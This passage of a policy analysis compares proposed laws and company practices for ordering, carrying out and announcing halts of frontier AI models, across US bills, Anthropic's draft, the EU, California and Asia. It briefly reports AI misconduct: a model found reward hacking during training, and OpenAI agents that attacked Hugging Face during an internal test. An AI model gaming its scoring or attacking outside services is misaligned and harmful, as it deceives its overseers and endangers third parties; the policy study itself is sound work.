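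The developer could also apply to have the order lifted. The Secretary would have to answer within 14 days, and to lift the order if the developer met its criteria or the danger had passed. But the Secretary, who issued the order, would also make this decision, and can choose the officer who runs the hearing. The Kill Switch Act is harsher on a company before a halt but would let it go to a judge on the first day.

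The FRONTIER Act would also bar the approach that officials took with Fable. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a developer could sue anyone who tried. Officials could still cite another reason, such as foreign access, so the protection depends on how closely a judge examines that reason.

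It is less clear whether Anthropic's main defence of Fable, that other models could do the same thing, would succeed under the bill. Help with a cyberweapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if that help is not publicly available, which favours the developer. But the exemption for public information does not cover information that people can get only from another AI model. The two clauses could lead to a long argument when the department needs a quick answer.

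The bill might not cover some models. It applies only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. The threshold will probably need to fall as training becomes more efficient.

### Who else would hear early under the FRONTIER Act

The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess how they manage catastrophic risks. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. It would usually also have to send a fuller report to the department and the developer simultaneously, within seven days. If the verifier used all the time allowed, officials would learn of the risk about four days before the developer received the report.

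That would help them prepare a halt without alerting the developer, much as a drug trial's monitoring board studies the results without the sponsor. But here the developer chooses and pays the verifier, and a verifier that hopes to keep its client may be tempted to tell the developer about the problem informally first.

Under the bill, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them break it. A cloud company would therefore be bound only once it has actual notice of the order. Officials who expect the developer to resist would have to notify its cloud suppliers directly, which the bill allows, but it does not specify when.

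### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with safeguards to keep officials from misusing the power. The leaked draft turns that position into a bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous, separate from anything an independent evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. If the court agreed with the department, it could suspend the model for an initial 45 days, Rijo reports.

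American judges usually give some weight to an agency's expertise. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, a judge who was unsure whether a model was dangerous would have no reason to side with the department. That would protect a developer from a careless official, but few judges have experience testing AI models.

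The draft would also require the court to consider the harm that a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and objected that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on. The department's case would presumably be about that harm, so a judge could hardly ignore it. Still, because the draft lists only the harm of a halt, the developer's lawyers could argue that this harm matters more.

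According to Hashim, the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin objected that this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that other safety advocates made the same complaint.

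Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts already can with urgent dangers from chemicals or in workplaces. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement. Cimino called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said it needed protection against abuse, but he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said Anthropic would rewrite the language on state laws to make clear that states could regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

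Mowshowitz did not think this went far enough. He argued that workplace and chemical accidents cause ordinary amounts of harm, but a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so a government should be able to take the model down first and argue later, under a formal procedure that the company can quickly challenge in court. He pointed out that under the workplace-safety law Cimino seemed to have in mind, a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. If Anthropic copied that law closely, its draft would come close to the act-first approach it seems designed to prevent.

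Both sides want a court involved early, and both accept that some cases cannot wait. They disagree about who bears the burden of the first few days. Mowshowitz has the better argument when a model could do irreversible harm in that time. Anthropic's concern about abuse is reasonable, given how officials treated the company in 2026, but its draft would have done little to prevent that treatment. Cimino said the new power would not replace export controls or other national security powers, so officials could still have halted Fable in the same way. The FRONTIER Act would do more to protect Anthropic from a repeat.

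### Europe's slower procedure

The Commission must hear a company before restricting or recalling its general-purpose model, unless the matter is urgent. It relies on fines to make the company comply.

National authorities handle high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring and medicine. If a system breaks the rules, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority acts itself only if the company does not. If the EU then finds one country's measure justified, every other member state must take measures too, Perez notes. A company therefore has a strong incentive to settle with the first authority that contacts it, and the long deadline gives it time to do so.

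EU law also relies on companies to halt their own systems. A business that uses a high-risk system and has reason to think it is dangerous must suspend it, then tell the supplier and the authority. Developers of general-purpose models who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they make that judgment themselves.

### Published triggers in California

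California has come closest to writing the published-trigger view into law. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to state beforehand the conditions under which they would do so. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A more recent bill, the PAUSE Act, had a trigger that a computer could apply. If a user of a companion chatbot gave a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had read the message in context and decided what to do. The bill would have barred the company from describing the pause as a punishment. Perez reports that this bill did not become law either. The pause would have worked much like a stock exchange's trading halt, with a clear threshold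 and a human check soon afterwards, but it would have affected only one conversation, and someone in distress might have found the silence frightening.

Newsom returned to the subject in 2026 and set a deadline of 16 November for a study of a kill switch for frontier AI, according to coverage that Rijo cites. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on disclosing, auditing and reporting catastrophic risks, but it does not list rules that require the ability to shut a model down. California could therefore probably require a kill switch even if Congress passed the bill.

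### Who would tell the users

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have to tell users about the order as soon as practicable and explain how it might affect them. This notice would be of some use to a hospital, but it could arrive after the model had been shut down. The bill addresses this problem mostly through preparation. Officials writing the rules on shutdown capability would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to slow a model down, disable one function, or move dependent work to a backup or an older version.

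The FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to tell users about an order. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, so a customer could lose a model for up to 45 days without any official explanation. The news would spread anyway if the model was popular, and the developer would probably give its own account.

China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require companies to notify users before a service ends. In the EU, a supplier that corrects or withdraws a high-risk system must inform the businesses that distribute or use it. Perez points out that these European duties set the order in which people hear about a problem but not the order in which they act, and don't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. The Kill Switch Act requires the company to confirm this, and the department must then check.

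### What forty sets of rules leave out

The EU's gap is common. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including national laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Only seven contained a binding rule that let a public authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required the ability to halt a system. They were the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Chinese measures and two Korean acts.

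Even those seven mostly stop a service or a sale rather than a running system. California's law, for example, gives an AI provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

Vietnam has the fullest rule. After a serious incident, the developer must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has "good cause" to refuse. The recipient can therefore object before the halt, but it also decides, at least at first, whether its own objection is good enough. Because so many agencies can make the request, each may assume that another will.

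None of the forty instruments fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what records to preserve, or when the system may return to service. The FRONTIER Act would partly address the return to service by requiring every order to state what would end it. The Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating data.

Coordination is hardest with AI agents. An agent combines a model with a program that acts through other services. Perez lists six places where someone could stop an agent: the model's output, the program's connections to outside tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control these. If the developer stops only the model, other services may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. Officials may therefore have to give confidential notice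 to more companies to halt an agent than to halt a chatbot.

The survey covers only rules written for AI, so the shortage it found is of procedures designed for AI. It excludes vehicle law, which California used against Cruise and Waymo, and does not count export controls as AI rules.

Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80%. In 632 of the 972, a stop was possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. For agents, technology was missing more often than legal authority, which was missing in only 14% of cases. A new power to order halts might therefore do little about agents unless companies also had to build a way to stop them, as the Kill Switch Act would require.

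These figures are rough. Perez counted deepfakes and similar harms as lacking legal authority, which partly explains the large total. The reversal for agents is based on 35 cases. Only six of the 30 cases where the technology was missing involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots.

### How companies have paused their own work

OpenAI's published framework commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger, until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level in hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools, but Perez reports that development continued.

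OpenAI made this decision itself and announced it on 7 August. It had little reason to warn anyone, since customers did not yet have Astra and so lost nothing. The episode also shows the difficulty of having a company judge whether its own trigger has been met. OpenAI's framework requires a halt when a model reaches the threshold, but the company had found only that the model might have reached it. OpenAI could reasonably say that it had acted before it had to, while an outsider could equally say that it should have stopped completely because it could not rule out a critical danger. The framework does not settle which view is right.

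Anthropic told the public about two of its pauses only months later. In August 2026 it disclosed that in February it had reversed some of the training of Mythos Preview after finding *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored instead of doing the task. It had also frozen some of its training environments in April. Keeping the pauses secret did not hinder them, because Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to cooperate, but it kept regulators and rivals from learning about a problem they might have had to deal with too. The FRONTIER Act would shorten such delays by normally requiring large developers to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal models every three months.

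Microsoft's 2022 internal standard requires developers to describe how they would return a system to an earlier version or turn off a feature, and how long each change would take to reach every user. A board or regulator planning a halt would need to know those times before deciding how much notice to give.

None of these procedures helps outsiders endangered by a company's internal test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents in July without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a developer 15 days to report to Homeland Security. Neither bill would require the developer to warn the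 company under attack.
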